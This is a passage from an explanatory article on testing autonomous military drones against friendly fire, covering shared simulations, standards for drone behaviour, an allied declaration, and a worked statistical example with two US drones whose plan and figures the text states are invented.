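Steckler would let users test cheap, simple systems in the field and reserve closer scrutiny for complex ones. He also wants more simulation facilities and specialists who attack autonomous systems as an enemy would. Matching scrutiny to price and complexity is a sensible compromise for a single weapon, but price is a poor guide to the danger a system poses in a group. A cheap drone that strays towards an air-defence battery can set off a chain of serious mistakes. The amount of testing should also depend on which other systems will be nearby and what they can shoot.

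The shared simulation tools that CNAS recommends could save time as well as improve safety. Under the simulation manual, a programme manager must make agreements with the owners of any outside models the programme needs. If ten programmes all have to test with one another, they may need 45 separate agreements. With a common simulation, they would need only ten, one for each programme. The Department of Defense's guidebook also favours standardised, accredited test environments and simulations that the government owns.

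A shared simulation would also expose every programme to the same mistakes. If it underestimated jamming, all ten programmes could pass because of that one common-cause error. Testers would still need a second, independently built model for some of the most dangerous encounters.

Wallin also proposes common standards for how autonomous systems behave around one another. Testers could then check each new drone against one standard before trying it alongside particular systems. But AI software can change within weeks, much faster than military standards usually do. An enemy who learned the standard could also copy the behaviour that marks a drone as friendly, or provoke a response that looks hostile, so tests of any such standard should include an enemy who knows it. Senator Gallego (2026) raised a related concern in a letter about Directive 3000.09, asking how the Pentagon balances rapid adoption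 with preventing manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire".

### Rules shared with allies

Friendly fire between allies raises a further problem because no single country's test office controls both systems. The main international text the guidebook discusses is a 2023 political declaration on military AI and autonomy. Fifty-eight countries have endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but Russia, China and India have not.

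The declaration calls for explicit, well-defined uses and rigorous testing throughout a system's life. Countries should confirm that systems that keep learning have not lost critical safety features, or had them degrade, and should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are compatible with the American manuals but much less specific. As the guidebook summarises them, they include no accreditation step and no comparison between simulated and live results. Two allies could both follow the declaration and still send their drones into the same airspace without having tested them together.

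### One claim taken through the steps

An example with two real American drones shows what the simulation manual's steps would involve. Anduril's YFQ-44A is an uncrewed wingman for fighter jets, and the LUCAS is a cheap attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. A YFQ-44A hunting Shaheds could meet a LUCAS, which closely resembles them. The claim to test is that these two types will not attack each other under a given airspace plan. The plan, rules and figures that follow are invented.

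The team starts by defining the intended use. The plan gives the LUCAS a corridor 4 kilometres wide, open from 02:00 to 03:00, beside an area where YFQ-44As patrol. A YFQ-44A may fire without human approval if two separate checks both fail to identify an aircraft as friendly. The simulation must estimate how often a YFQ-44A would fire on a LUCAS at night, with particular versions of both drones' software. In this example the LUCAS attacks only fixed points on the ground, so the team can rule out an attack on a parked YFQ-44A by checking the target list against the YFQ-44As' parking locations.

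The test agency then sets two criteria. The first is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the rate of wrongful shots is no more than one in 10,000 encounters. The second is that the YFQ-44As destroy at least 90 per cent of the Shaheds, so that a drone that never fires cannot pass. Both criteria apply separately with and without jamming, because good results in many encounters without jamming could otherwise hide failures under jamming. If the simulation were perfectly accurate, 30,000 independent encounters with jamming and 30,000 without, all free of wrongful shots, would satisfy the first criterion by the rule of three.

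To verify the program, engineers deliberately mislabel a LUCAS as hostile. They then confirm that the YFQ-44A fires, that its missile can hit the LUCAS, and that the log records a friendly loss.

To validate the simulation, testers fly a real LUCAS past a real YFQ-44A that carries no live missiles. Suppose the simulation predicts that each identification check will fail on 10 per cent of passes. The testers agree to reject the model if a given check fails five or more times in 20 passes, because the chance of that is only about 4 per cent if the prediction is correct. But if the true failure rate is 20 per cent, the chance of five or more failures is still only 37 per cent, so the testers would probably not detect that the simulated rate was half the real one.

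With 100 passes and a limit of 16 failures, they would detect the same error 87 per cent of the time. They therefore fly 100 passes that the engineers have not used to adjust the simulation, and repeat them under jamming. If the range does not permit jamming, they test the radios in a shielded chamber and separately test the connections to the other parts.

Suppose each check fails 12 times in 100 passes. That result is consistent with the simulated failure rate of 10 per cent, but also with a true rate of about 20 per cent. A wrongful shot requires both checks to fail. If they fail independently, doubling both rates makes wrongful shots four times as common, and the team would need 120,000 clean encounters of each kind instead of 30,000. If jamming can defeat both checks at once, as it did at the bridge, the testers must instead measure how often the checks fail together.

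The agency can now decide whether to accredit the simulation for this use, before the team starts the runs for record. The encounters must cover many different scenes to count as independent. If one encounter ends in a wrongful shot, the upper limit rises to about one in 6,300 after the fourfold correction, and the claim fails.

If none does, and the YFQ-44As destroy enough Shaheds, the evidence supports a narrower version of the claim, that under this plan and with this software, a YFQ-44A should fire on a LUCAS in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, provided that the simulation's error is no worse than the team allowed for. The result would need review whenever either manufacturer changed its software or planners moved the corridor. It would also not cover a missile battery beneath that corridor, which might still mistake the LUCAS for a Shahed.
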